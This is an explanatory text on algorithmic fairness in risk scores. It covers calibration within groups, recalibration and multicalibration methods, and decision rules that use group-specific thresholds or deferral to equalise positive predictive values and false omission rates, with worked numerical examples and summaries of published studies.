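In the loan example from Garg and colleagues, the lender can calculate the orange group's PPV of 78% from the group's 36 approved applicants. To calculate the true positive rate of 70%, the lender would also need to know that 12 of the refused applicants would have repaid. Full predictive value parity also requires this information, because it includes the FOR, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

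What happens to flagged people determines which measure can be calculated. A court that detains them can't observe whether they would have been re-arrested if released, so it can calculate the false omission rate (FOR) but not the positive predictive value (PPV).

A lender also can't always tell from a group's PPV how to change it. It can use its existing borrowers' repayment records to calculate the group's PPV at a higher threshold. But it has no such records for the people it would newly approve at a lower threshold, so it has to rely on their scores being calibrated.

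## Calibrating scores within groups and its effect on predictive values

Few real scores are exactly calibrated within groups. When a score overstates or understates risk in one group, the error changes the PPV gap that the score distributions already produce. Recalibrating the score for each group can make decisions more accurate, but it does not reliably bring the groups' PPVs closer together.

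Suppose that, in the running example, members of group B who score 0.6 have the outcome only 45% of the time, while every other score is accurate. The threshold of 0.5 still flags the same people, but group B's PPV falls from 66.7% to (0.20 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.8) / 0.30 = 56.7%. Group A's PPV is still 71.4%, so the gap grows from 4.8 points to 14.8.

### How well ordinary training calibrates scores

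Ordinary training looks for the score with the lowest average prediction loss and imposes no fairness constraint. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that such a score can be badly calibrated within groups only if its loss is well above the lowest possible. Their benchmark is the score that gives each person the exact chance of the outcome, given both her recorded features and her group. Let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of a score *f*, and *L*\* the average loss of the benchmark. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome frequency among members of her group with that score. If the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome, then

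calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(*L*(*f*) − *L*\*),

and within a single group *a*,

calibration gap in *a* ≤ 2 × √((*L*(*f*) − *L*\*) / P(*A* = *a*)).

The same limits apply to departures from sufficiency. Logistic loss, the other common choice, changes only the constant.

With squared loss, the excess *L*(*f*) − *L*\* equals the average squared difference between people's scores and their exact chances. If this excess is small, most scores are nearly right, and the scores in any large group are nearly right on average.

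In the variant, a tenth of the whole population has a score that is 0.15 too high. If score and group are the only information available, the excess loss is 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225, and the limit on group B's calibration gap is about 13 percentage points. A fifth of group B's members have scores that are wrong by 15 points, so the actual gap is 3 points, well below the limit. The limit applies to all members of the group, flagged or not. Among the flagged members, the average error is 10 points.

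The excess loss has three sources:

- The training data are finite, so the trained score is worse than the best score that its type of model could produce.
- The type of model may be too simple to capture how the features relate to the outcome.
- The features may not reveal the person's group, although group matters for the outcome.

More data reduces the first source and a more flexible model reduces the second, but neither affects the third. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women who all score 0.5, 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the outcome. If nothing in the features distinguishes the men from the women, the excess loss stays at 0.01 and the calibration gap at 10 points, no matter how many people the developer adds to the training data.

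The limit is also looser for smaller groups. With an excess loss of 0.0001, it is 2.8 points for a group that makes up half of the population and 20 points for one that makes up 1%. Liu and colleagues also construct cases in which no learning method does much better than ordinary training. In those cases, the calibration gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of people in the training data, so halving the gap takes four times as many people.

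In their own 2018 experiments, they trained a logistic regression model on the Adult income data, which cover 48,842 people. Its scores were approximately calibrated by race and by gender. Removing the group attribute from the features made calibration only slightly worse. The calibration gap grew when they used fewer features or less training data, as the theory predicts.

Hsu and colleagues got less reassuring results in 2023, when they compared more than twenty methods on ten datasets and measured calibration error in the worst-calibrated group. Methods that used group membership when scoring people had the lowest error on seven datasets with XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, and on eight with neural networks. The simplest method, adding the group to the model's features, had the lowest error most often. They advise practitioners not to rely too heavily on the theory, because commonly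 used models still gain a lot from group data.

### Testing whether a score means the same thing in each group

To detect miscalibration, an auditor has to estimate, for each group, how often people with a given score have the outcome. Standard methods treat every observation as independent, but on an online platform or in medical testing, the same person may appear many times.

Suppose that 100 users with a certain score appear once each and 40 of them have the outcome. Another user with that score appears 1,000 times and has the outcome in 900 of those appearances. Pooling the observations gives a frequency of 85%, while averaging over users gives 40%.

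DiCiccio and colleagues developed a test in 2023 that counts users rather than observations. For each group, it estimates the outcome frequency at score *s* as

Σ*ₘ* (1/*nₘ*) Σ*ᵢ* *Yₘᵢ* K((*Sₘᵢ* − *s*)/*h*) / Σ*ₘ* (1/*nₘ*) Σ*ᵢ* K((*Sₘᵢ* − *s*)/*h*).

Here *nₘ* is the number of observations of user *m*, and K is a weight that declines as the observed score gets further from *s*, at a rate set by the bandwidth *h*. Dividing by *nₘ* stops a frequent user from dominating the estimate. The margin of error assumes only that different users are independent. The auditor compares the groups at a fixed set of scores and uses a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

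In a simulation, two groups had 50,000 observations each, with slightly lower outcome frequencies in group 1. Group 1 then gained ten users, each with 1,000 observations and unusually high outcome frequencies. After that, an analysis that treated all observations as independent mostly found higher frequencies in group 1, while the new test still found lower ones. An auditor using the first analysis could have mistaken the direction of the score's bias and recalibrated it the wrong way.

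### Three ways to recalibrate a group

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often the outcome occurs among people who receive that score. To calibrate within groups, the developer fits a separate correction for each group, preferably on data held out from training.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the outcomes. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it needs little data, but it can't correct an error that affects just one part of the scale. Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases as the score rises. If 50 of 100 people who score 0.4 have the outcome and 45 of 100 people who score 0.6 have it, isotonic regression gives all 200 a score of 0.475. Binning divides the scale into intervals and gives everyone in an interval a score equal to the outcome frequency there.

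The table shows what each method would do to group B in the variant, given enough data to remove chance variation. The binning uses one interval below 0.5 and one above.

| Original score | Outcome frequency | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

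Isotonic regression recovers the frequencies exactly. Platt scaling spreads the correction over the whole scale and leaves the score of 0.6 too high. The binned score is calibrated, since 57% of the people who receive 0.57 have the outcome, but it no longer distinguishes a 45% chance from an 80% chance.

DiCiccio and colleagues recommend using the estimates from their test instead. These estimates do not require the curve to be logistic or steadily rising, but they usually need more data.

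### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated in a large group but wrong for many of its members, as the neighbourhood score was in the redlining example. To limit such errors, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group of a large collection. The groups may overlap, and the collection could include every group defined by a combination of up to four recorded attributes. A score is α-multicalibrated if, in each group, the outcome frequency at each score differs from that score by at most α, with an allowance for scores that very few members receive.

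Their algorithm starts from any existing score and corrects it step by step, as *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) explains in outline:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bins of equal width.
2. In each group and bin, compare the average score with the outcome frequency.
3. If they differ by more than α somewhere, shift the scores of the people there to remove the difference.
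4. Repeat until no such difference remains, then give everyone in a bin the bin's average score.

The adjustments must be repeated because the groups overlap. For example, raising women's scores may make the scores of people over 60 too high. The process still ends, because shifting a set of scores by their average error *d* lowers the mean squared error among those people by *d*², and the total squared error can't fall below zero.

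The number of people the algorithm needs data on grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply with precision. In the published guarantee, this number is proportional to 1/α^5.5, so halving α multiplies it by about 45. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. For any existing score, there is an α-multicalibrated score whose mean squared error is higher by less than 6α. This bound is weak. With α at 0.01, it allows an increase of 0.06, while giving everyone a score of 0.5 produces a total error of just 0.25. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) states their result more strongly, noting that the corrections can only lower the expected loss, provided the developer accepts a more complex model. Both results are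 about the whole population, so they may not hold exactly for a score that a developer corrects using a sample.

### Whether recalibration works, and what it costs in accuracy

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They compared the results with those from no correction and from ordinary recalibration, which fits one curve to the whole population. The table gives results for a survey of medical spending that covers about 11,000 people. The multicalibration columns show results for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The error is the average distance, in percentage points, between scores and outcome frequencies in the worst-calibrated group.

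| Model | Error: no correction | Error: isotonic | Error: multicalibration | Accuracy: no correction | Accuracy: isotonic | Accuracy: multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 86.3% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 85.7% | 84.7% | 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 71.4% | 83.1% | 83.5% |

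The neural network and the random forest were already fairly well calibrated in every group, and neither correction improved them. Either correction raised the accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple method that tends to give extreme scores, by about 12 points. The multicalibration results are identical for every model, probably because the settings chosen as best reserved all the training data for the correction, leaving none to train the original model.

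Data reserved for the correction can't be used to train the model, which explains much of the loss of accuracy. On a set of mortgage applications, Hansen and colleagues got the best calibration in a neural network's worst group by reserving 40% of the training data for the correction, but the highest accuracy by reserving 10%. Reserving 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

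The multicalibration algorithm did better on text and images, where there were more data. It reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests. On medical images, the error fell from 7 points to 2 with almost no loss of accuracy. Even on text and images, ordinary isotonic regression sometimes matched or beat it. For a model that detects toxic comments, the error was 6.0 points without correction, 4.3 with multicalibration and 3.2 with isotonic regression.

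Newer work partly confirms this. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) also finds isotonic regression hard to beat, and warns that measures of subgroup calibration are mostly noise unless they account for the uncertainty in each group's estimate. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the algorithms' repeated rounding of scores into bins.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, avoid fixed bins in *MCGrad*. Their method trains decision trees on the current score and each person's features, so the trees can find combinations of the two where the score is wrong. It repeats this with the corrected score until predictions for people outside the training data stop improving. If the first round does not help, the method keeps the original score.

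They tested it on 11 datasets, starting from logistic regression models. Across a very large set of possible groups, it reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. When they counted only a few groups specified in advance, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36%. Log loss, which measures the quality of the predictions, improved by 10%, though some of that improvement probably comes from adding decision trees to a simple model rather than from calibration.

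This problem does not affect the evidence from Meta's own systems, because the 27 models in one trial already consisted of decision trees. The new method outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of them. The trial compared general performance, so although it shows that the correction does not reduce accuracy, it does not show that the scores became fairer.

Hsu and colleagues likewise found that overall accuracy varied little between methods. But without group data, neither ordinary recalibration nor multicalibration reliably reduced the worst group's error below that of a model tuned only for accuracy. They suggest that a correction fitted to everyone mostly benefits the largest group, which is rarely the worst calibrated.

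Corrections have worked best in medicine, where established risk formulas are often applied to populations very different from those their designers studied. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adapted the multicalibration algorithm to two such formulas, one for heart disease and one for bone fractures. Each test included more than a million patients, grouped by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

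Both formulas were well calibrated overall. The study's abstract on SlidesLive (2019) reports a ratio for each group that compares predicted with observed risk and equals 1 when they match. For heart disease, a fifth of the groups had ratios above 1.49 and another fifth had ratios below 0.81. After the correction, those cut-offs were 1.07 and 0.97. The formulas also ranked patients by risk very slightly better. The final paper reports that the variance of the ratios fell by 98.8% for heart disease and 94.3% for fractures.

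The design favoured the algorithm in two ways. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that every group had at least 5,000 members and that the test patients came from the same health provider as those used for the correction.

Simpler corrections have also helped, though not in every group. A 2024 American study, *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment*, found that heart-risk equations overestimated ten-year risk by 68% for white women and 125% for black men in one large health system. Recalibration brought the estimates closer to the observed rates for every combination of race and sex except white women. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibrating one version of the equations improved calibration by sex and ethnicity in one cohort of Singaporean patients. In a second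 cohort, the recalibrated version still misestimated risk for Chinese men and for Chinese and Malay women.

### Splitting a PPV gap into two parts

These tests judge recalibration by calibration error and predictive performance, which do not show how it affects a PPV gap. Separating the part of the gap due to miscalibration from the part due to score distributions helps show this effect.

Let *c*_A and *c*_B be the outcome frequencies in groups A and B at a given score, and let *w*_A and *w*_B be the shares of each group's flagged members who have that score. Each group's PPV is the sum of *c* × *w* over the flagged scores. Subtracting one PPV from the other, and adding and subtracting Σ *c*_A *w*_B, gives

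PPV_A − PPV_B = Σ (*c*_A − *c*_B) *w*_B + Σ *c*_A (*w*_A − *w*_B).

The first sum is the part due to miscalibration. It is zero if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups. The second is the part due to score distributions, and it is zero if the flagged members of both groups have the same mix of scores. In the variant, the groups' outcome frequencies differ only at 0.6:

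- Miscalibration: (0.60 − 0.45) × 0.667 = 10.0 points
- Score distributions: 0.60 × (0.429 − 0.667) + 0.80 × (0.571 − 0.333) = 4.8 points

The second part is the gap that existed when the score was accurate. The split depends on which group's shares are used to weight the miscalibration. Using group A's shares instead of group B's gives 6.4 points for miscalibration and 8.3 for score distributions. An auditor who reports such a split should therefore state which group's shares she used.

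Exact recalibration gives the affected members of group B a score of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the rule now flags only the members of group B who score 0.8. Because this changes who is flagged, recalibration does not simply remove the 10.0 points and leave 4.8.

| | Before recalibration | After exact recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Group B flagged | 30% | 10% |
| PPV, A / B | 71.4% / 56.7% | 71.4% / 80.0% |
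| PPV gap, A minus B | 14.8 points | −8.6 points |
| FOR, A / B | 33.3% / 25.7% | 33.3% / 30.0% |
| Correct decisions in group B | 69% | 71% |

The gap has reversed and now comes entirely from the difference in the groups' score distributions. The decisions are more accurate because most of the people the rule no longer flags do not have the outcome. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that recalibrating a score and keeping one threshold is equivalent to using group-specific thresholds on the original score. Here, recalibrating is equivalent to raising group B's threshold to 0.7.

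The effect also depends on the calibration method. Platt scaling and binning both leave the affected members of group B above 0.5, so the rule flags the same people as before and the gap in predictive values stays at 14.8 points. Binning calibrates the score perfectly within both groups, but the gap is still three times as large as in the original example.

Recalibration changes a group's PPV only by moving people across the threshold, so its effect on the gap depends on which people it moves. Suppose the scores in the original example are accurate, except that people in one group who score 0.4 have the outcome 55% of the time. Recalibration raises their scores to 0.55, so they are now flagged, and their group's PPV falls. The gap narrows from 4.8 points to 1.1 if they belong to group A and widens to 9.4 if they belong to group B.

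## Decision rules that equalise predictive values

A decision-maker who knows each person's score and group can usually equalise the groups' positive predictive values (PPVs), or their false omission rates (FORs), by giving each group its own threshold. Equalising both at once is harder, and often means flagging some people but not higher-scored members of their own group.

### A separate threshold for each group

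In the running example, the decision-maker can close the PPV gap in either of two ways. She can be stricter with group B and flag all its members who score 0.8 but only a random 37.5% of those who score 0.6. Or she can be more lenient with group A and also flag 62.5% of its members who score 0.4.

| Rule | Flagged, A / B | PPV, A / B | FOR, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 70% / 30% | 71.4% / 66.7% | 33.3% / 25.7% |
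| Stricter with group B | 70% / 17.5% | 71.4% / 71.4% | 33.3% / 30.9% |
| More lenient with group A | 82.5% / 30% | 66.7% / 66.7% | 28.6% / 25.7% |

The two routes are equally accurate. Each changes the decision for 12.5% of one group and lowers the share of correct decisions in that group by 2.5 percentage points. Both narrow the FOR gap without closing it.

Canetti and colleagues prove that this approach works whenever the score is calibrated within groups and takes the same two or more values in every group. Group-specific thresholds can then give all groups the same PPV, at any value between the highest base rate and the top score (60% to 80% in the running example). As the threshold rises, a group's PPV climbs from its base rate to the top score. Flagging a random fraction of the people exactly at the threshold makes this increase continuous, so the PPV can take any value in that range.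 The same reasoning applies to FORs between the bottom score and the lowest base rate.

If the groups have no score values in common, there may be no rule that equalises their PPVs, as in the earlier example of a forecaster who gives everyone their group's base rate. In that example, no rule can equalise the FORs either, unless it flags everyone in one of the groups.

### Equalising both values with thresholds

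Canetti and colleagues also argue that thresholds cannot always equalise both PPV and FOR across groups. In their example, two groups each have a base rate of 50%, but one group's scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, while the other's are concentrated around 0.5. Because the base rates are equal, the groups could have the same PPV and FOR only if they also had the same selection rate. But when thresholds flag the same share of each group, the flagged members of the more spread-out group generally have higher scores, which gives that group a higher PPV.

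Groups C and D from earlier have the same structure. At a threshold of 0.5, their PPVs are 76% and 64%. Raising group D's PPV to 76% means flagging only 12.5% of the group, which increases its FOR to 46%, compared with 24% in group C.

However, the argument does not account for the most extreme thresholds. Suppose the decision-maker flags everyone in group D who scores 0.8 and a random quarter of those in group C who do, which is 10% of each group. Both PPVs are then 80%, and both FORs are 46.7%. The same approach works in the example from Canetti and colleagues if only people who score 0.9 are flagged. In groups C and D, thresholds can equalise both values only by flagging at most 10% of each group or at least 90%, which few decision-makers would want. With continuous scores, even this is not possible.

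### Deferring some decisions

A decision-maker has more freedom if she can defer some cases to someone else. For example, a risk tool could label some prisoners high or low risk and give the parole board no advice about the others. Canetti and colleagues give each group two thresholds. The rule flags people above the upper one, passes over people below the lower one and defers everyone in between. When all groups share the same score values, some choice of thresholds always equalises both the PPVs and the FORs among the decided cases.

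In the running example, being stricter with group B left an FOR of 33.3% in group A and 30.9% in group B. The decision-maker can remove this difference by deferring two-fifths of the group A members who score 0.4. This removes some of the riskier people from group A's unflagged members and lowers the group's FOR to 30.9%. Overall, she defers 8% of group A and nobody in group B.

Deferral can also equalise the true and false positive rates among decided cases. The decision-maker defers enough people at each score that the decided members of both groups have the same score distribution. Any single threshold then gives both groups the same positive and negative predictive values and the same true and false positive rates.

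To turn a group's distribution *w*(*s*) into a target distribution *w*\*(*s*), she decides a fraction *k* × *w*\*(*s*)/*w*(*s*) of the cases at each score. Here *k* is the smallest value of *w*(*s*)/*w*\*(*s*), and it is also the share of the whole group that she decides. In the running example, she can decide 60% of each group and defer the other 40%:

- In group A, she defers people who make up 10% of the group and score 0.6, and people who make up 30% of the group and score 0.8.
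- In group B, she defers people who make up 40% of the group and score 0.2.

At a threshold of 0.5, both groups then have a PPV and a true positive rate of 66.7%, and a FOR and a false positive rate of 33.3%.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the decided cases have a base rate of 50% in both groups. The difference in base rates is now among the deferred cases, and whoever decides those will face it again. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the whole process, including those later decisions, still can't equalise all four measures.

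The method also defers people whose outcomes are relatively easy to predict. Three-quarters of the members of group A who score 0.8 get no decision, while everyone who scores 0.4 gets one. A system that deferred uncertain cases would do roughly the opposite. The number of deferrals can also be large. In the COMPAS data, matching the score distribution of white defendants to that of black defendants meant deferring 67% of the white defendants.

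### When separate thresholds are the best rule

Many rules can satisfy PPV parity, so the decision-maker also needs to know which one results in the fewest or least harmful mistakes. Zeng and colleagues give each false positive a weight of *c* and each false negative a weight of 1 − *c*, which makes *c* the best threshold when there is no fairness constraint.

Flagging a person who scores *s*, rather than passing them over, reduces the expected loss by *s* − *c*. A rule with a PPV of *v* in every group therefore reduces the total expected loss by (*v* − *c*) times the number of people it flags. For any fixed *v* above *c*, the best such rule is the one that flags the most people.

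Whom to flag depends on the group's base rate. If *v* is above the base rate, the decision-maker can flag the most people by starting at the top score and working down until the average score of those flagged falls to *v*, which is an ordinary threshold rule. If *v* is below the base rate, flagging everyone would make the average too high, so the decision-maker leaves out the people with the highest scores, because this lowers the average to *v* with the fewest people left out.

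Zeng and colleagues rule out this second possibility when every group's PPV at the ordinary threshold *c* is at least as high as the highest base rate. Every best rule under PPV parity then uses group-specific thresholds. The running example meets this condition, because the lower PPV is 66.7% and the higher base rate is 60%. The condition always holds when *c* is at least as high as every base rate, since no group's PPV at that threshold can be below *c*.

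Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's chance of the outcome from the person's features and group.
2. Check the condition, using each group's estimated base rate and PPV at threshold *c*. If it fails, stop.
3. Choose a threshold for one group that makes its PPV at least as high as the highest base rate.
4. For every other group, find the threshold that brings its PPV closest to that value. Because PPV rises with the threshold, the algorithm can repeatedly halve the range it has to search.
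5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over a grid of thresholds for the first group, and keep the combination with the lowest weighted loss.

The algorithm doesn't randomise at the threshold, and it estimates PPVs from a sample, so parity is only approximate. Zeng and colleagues tested it on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 5,000 for testing. They measured disparity as the sum of the distances between each group's PPV and the overall PPV. When the base rates were 20% and 60%, the algorithm reduced this sum from 0.113 to 0.038, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. When both base rates were 20%, ordinary training was already fair in theory, but the measured sum was still 0.046 without the algorithm and 0.049 with it. Much of the remaining disparity is therefore probably sampling error.

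### When the best rule rejects the highest scores

Baumann and colleagues show what happens when the best common PPV is below one group's base rate. Their example uses the simulated bank from earlier, which gains 7 on a repaid loan, loses 3 on a default and ordinarily lends at scores of 0.3 and above. The groups are the pair with base rates of about 40% and 60%. The bank maximises its total gain subject to PPV parity. The two populations in the table differ only in the groups' relative sizes.

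| Population | Approved in the 40% group | Approved in the 60% group | PPV in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of equal size | Scores of 0.44 and above | Scores of 0.08 and above | 60% |
| The 60% group is a tenth as large as the other | Scores of 0.37 and above | Scores of 0.84 and below | 56% |

In the second population, the bank approves applicants in the smaller group who are almost certain to default and rejects the 12% most likely to repay. It does this so that it can be more lenient with the larger group. Lowering that group's threshold from 0.44 to 0.37 gains the bank about 0.13 per member, but reduces the group's PPV to 56%. An ordinary threshold can't bring the smaller group's PPV down to match, because even approving everyone in that group gives 60%.

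The bank therefore has to reject good applicants, and loses about 0.74 per member of the smaller group by doing so. This would be a bad exchange if the groups were the same size, but with ten members of the larger group for every member of the smaller one, the bank gains about 1.3 for every 0.74 it loses.

Such rules reverse within-group ranking, which requires that no one be flagged ahead of a higher-scored member of the same group. Here, every approved applicant in the smaller group scores lower than every rejected one. The same can happen under FOR parity, where the best rule may leave the highest-scored members of a group unflagged. Baumann and colleagues point out that a court trying to avoid releasing people who would reoffend could end up releasing the highest-risk defendants in a small group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, warns more generally that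 some constraints meant to improve fairness leave certain subgroups much worse off.

Both populations fail the condition from Zeng and colleagues, because the PPV of the 40% group at the ordinary threshold is 51%. Ordinary thresholds are still best when the groups are the same size, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. Zeng and colleagues also prove that if one group's PPV at the ordinary threshold is below the other's base rate, thresholds stop being best once the first group makes up a large enough share of the population.

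The proof can require the larger group to be almost the whole population. Suppose that 20% of that group score at least 0.1 above *c*, but too low to be flagged under any threshold that satisfies parity. The proof then applies only if the group makes up more than 99% of the population. In the simulated bank example, 91% is enough.

### Full parity and within-group ranking

Full predictive value parity requires equal FORs as well as equal PPVs. In each group, only one ordinary threshold gives a particular PPV below the top score, and that threshold also determines the FOR. If the FORs differ, the decision-maker has to raise the lower one without changing either PPV.

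Under the stricter rule in the running example, both PPVs are 71.4%, while the FORs are 33.3% in group A and 30.9% in group B. To raise group B's FOR to 33.3%, the decision-maker has to flag 12.25% of the group instead of 17.5%. She can do this by flagging a random 70% of the people the threshold would flag. This keeps the average score of the flagged people, and therefore the PPV, the same, and adds the other 30% to the unflagged members. Raising the threshold instead would increase the PPV.

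Both predictive values are now equal across groups, but the rule does not follow the score ranking within group B. It flags some people who score 0.6 while passing over three in ten of those who score 0.8. Choosing people differently would not avoid this, because any rule with the same PPV and a higher FOR must pass over someone who scores higher than someone it flags.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that the best rule under full parity violates within-group ranking in all groups but one. Only the group whose threshold produces the highest FOR at the chosen PPV keeps its ranking. They acknowledge an exception when the groups' thresholds happen to give the same FOR as well as the same PPV. The running example has such a point, which is also the best one.

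### The region of reachable values

Benger and Ligett developed a way to find the best rule under full parity for discrete scores. For each group, they plot PPV on the horizontal axis and FOR on the vertical axis, and work out which points some decision rule can reach. They consider only rules whose PPV is at least as high as the FOR, because swapping the labels "flagged" and "unflagged" turns any other rule into one of these.

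Every rule with the same selection rate *m* lies on the same straight line, because the base rate equals *m* × PPV + (1 − *m*) × FOR. The line passes through the point where both values equal the base rate, which is the result of flagging people at random. Its slope is −*m*/(1 − *m*), so the FOR falls as the PPV rises. Flagging the highest-scored fraction *m* of the group gives the highest PPV and lowest FOR reachable on the line.

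The decision-maker can also reach all the points in between by applying the threshold rule to some people and flagging the others at random at the same rate *m*. For example, to get a PPV of 65% and a FOR of 30%, she must flag 22.9% of group B. A threshold with this selection rate has a PPV of 68.75%. If she applies it to each person with a probability of 88%, and otherwise flags them at random with a probability of 22.9%, the PPV falls to 65% and the FOR rises to 30%.

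The reachable region therefore consists of line segments that spread out from a single point, and its outer boundary consists of threshold rules. If *s*ₖ is the score at the threshold and *w*(*s*) is the share of the group with score *s*, the highest PPV at selection rate *m* is

PPV = *s*ₖ + *c*ₖ/*m*, where *c*ₖ = Σ *w*(*s*) × (*s* − *s*ₖ), summed over scores above *s*ₖ.

For thresholds at 0.4 in group A, *c*ₖ is 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.22. Flagging 80% of the group gives a PPV of 0.4 + 0.22/0.80 = 67.5%, and the base-rate equation gives a FOR of 30%.

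The boundary starts with a horizontal segment where the FOR equals the bottom score, and ends with a vertical one where the PPV equals the top score. Between them there is one curved piece for each of the other scores. The corners where these pieces meet correspond to thresholds that need no randomisation. Group A has corners at a PPV of 64.4% with a FOR of 20%, at 71.4% with 33.3%, and at 80% with 46.7%.

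### Finding the best rule for both groups

A rule satisfies full parity if it reaches the same point in every group, so Benger and Ligett look at where the groups' regions overlap. For any PPV, the lowest FOR that both groups can reach is the higher of their two boundary values. The group with the higher value, called the "active" group, uses an ordinary threshold, and the other group has to use a mixture.

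The common PPV must be above the highest base rate, and the common FOR must be below the lowest base rate. In the running example, a rule that flags only people who score 0.8 can't equalise FOR, because group A's FOR would be at least 46.7% and group B's can't be higher than its base rate of 38%. The highest PPV compatible with full parity is 72.6%.

The table shows the best rule at four possible PPVs, with false positives and false negatives weighted equally.

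| Common PPV | Lowest FOR, group A | Lowest FOR, group B | Lowest common FOR | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.0% | 20.0% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 66.7% |
| 65.5% | 25.4% | 25.4% | 25.4% | 69.2% |
| 66.7% | 28.6% | 25.7% | 28.6% | 68.9% |
| 71.4% | 33.3% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 68.6% |

Benger and Ligett prove that the best rule always lies on the boundary of the overlap. For a fixed overall selection rate, the loss falls as the common PPV rises, so the decision-maker should move as far out as both groups allow. Their algorithm follows the boundary from left to right:

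1. Start at the highest base rate.
2. Find the score at which each group's threshold falls. This determines the formula for each group's boundary until one of them reaches its next corner.
3. Solve a quadratic equation to find where the two curves cross before that corner, if they do.
4. On each side of a crossing, identify the active group and find the lowest loss. It is either at an end of the interval or at the solution of another quadratic equation.
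5. Move to the next interval, and continue to the highest possible PPV.
6. Choose the point with the lowest loss and construct each group's rule from it.

In the running example, both groups have a threshold of 0.4 when the PPV is between 64.4% and 66.7%. If *x* is the PPV, group A's FOR is (0.38*x* − 0.24)/(*x* − 0.62) and group B's is (0.30*x* − 0.152)/(*x* − 0.48). Setting the two FORs equal gives 0.08*x*² − 0.0844*x* + 0.02096 = 0, whose only solution in this interval is *x* = 0.655.

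This crossing is the best point. In both groups, the rule flags everyone who scores 0.6 or more. It also flags 81% of the people who score 0.4 in group A and 7% of those in group B. Overall, it flags 86% of group A and 31% of group B, and 69.2% of its decisions are correct, compared with 71% for the single threshold. The rule preserves the ranking within each group because it uses a threshold in both.

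At PPVs just above group A's base rate, group A's boundary is at the bottom score, 20%, and group B's is higher. At the upper end, group A's boundary has reached 38% and group B's is still lower, so the curves must cross. The same reasoning applies to any two groups with different base rates and the same top and bottom scores. Such groups always have a pair of thresholds that equalises both predictive values, provided the decision-maker can randomise at the threshold.

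The best point may still be elsewhere, depending on the score distributions and how bad each kind of mistake is. Benger and Ligett give an example in which no point on the overlap's boundary corresponds to an unrandomised threshold in either group.

The algorithm can also search for the rule closest to equalised odds among those that satisfy full parity. It measures closeness by the average distance between each group's true and false positive rates and those of the whole population. In the running example, this gives the same rule as minimising mistakes, but the groups' error rates remain far apart. The true positive rates are 94% in group A and 54% in group B, a wider gap than under the single threshold, where they are 83% and 53%.

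### Why more groups can leave no solution

Adding a group can shrink the overlap between the groups' reachable regions but cannot enlarge it. A new group may raise the highest base rate, which increases the minimum PPV, or reduce the lowest base rate, which lowers the maximum FOR. A group with an uninformative score can also shrink the overlap because its own reachable region is small.

Suppose a third group joins the running example. In this group, 2% of members score 0.2, 48% score 0.4, 48% score 0.6, and 2% score 0.8, so the base rate is 50%. Full parity with groups A and B requires a PPV above 60% and a FOR below 38%. But at a PPV of 60%, the third group's FOR is at least 39%, and its lowest possible FOR rises as the PPV rises. No rule can therefore achieve full parity across all three groups, although solutions exist for any two of them.

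Baumann and colleagues add that even when a solution still exists, a smaller overlap moves the groups further from their own best thresholds, which makes violations of within-group ranking more severe. With many groups, Benger and Ligett suggest looking for rules that minimise the differences in PPV and FOR rather than eliminate them.

Some rule always satisfies sufficiency in a purely formal sense if rules may treat everyone in a group alike. For example, flagging everyone in group A and no one in group B leaves FOR undefined for group A and PPV undefined for group B, so neither rate can be compared between the groups.

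### What each method assumes

All of these methods require each person's group membership at decision time. They differ in the scores they can use and in how much they randomise.

| Method | What it equalises | Scores | Randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds (Canetti and colleagues) | PPV or FOR | Discrete, with the same values in every group | At the threshold |
| Deferral (Canetti and colleagues) | PPV and FOR, or all four measures, among decided cases | Discrete, with the same values in every group | At the thresholds, or at every score |
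| FairBayes-DPP (Zeng and colleagues) | PPV | Probabilities estimated by a model | None |
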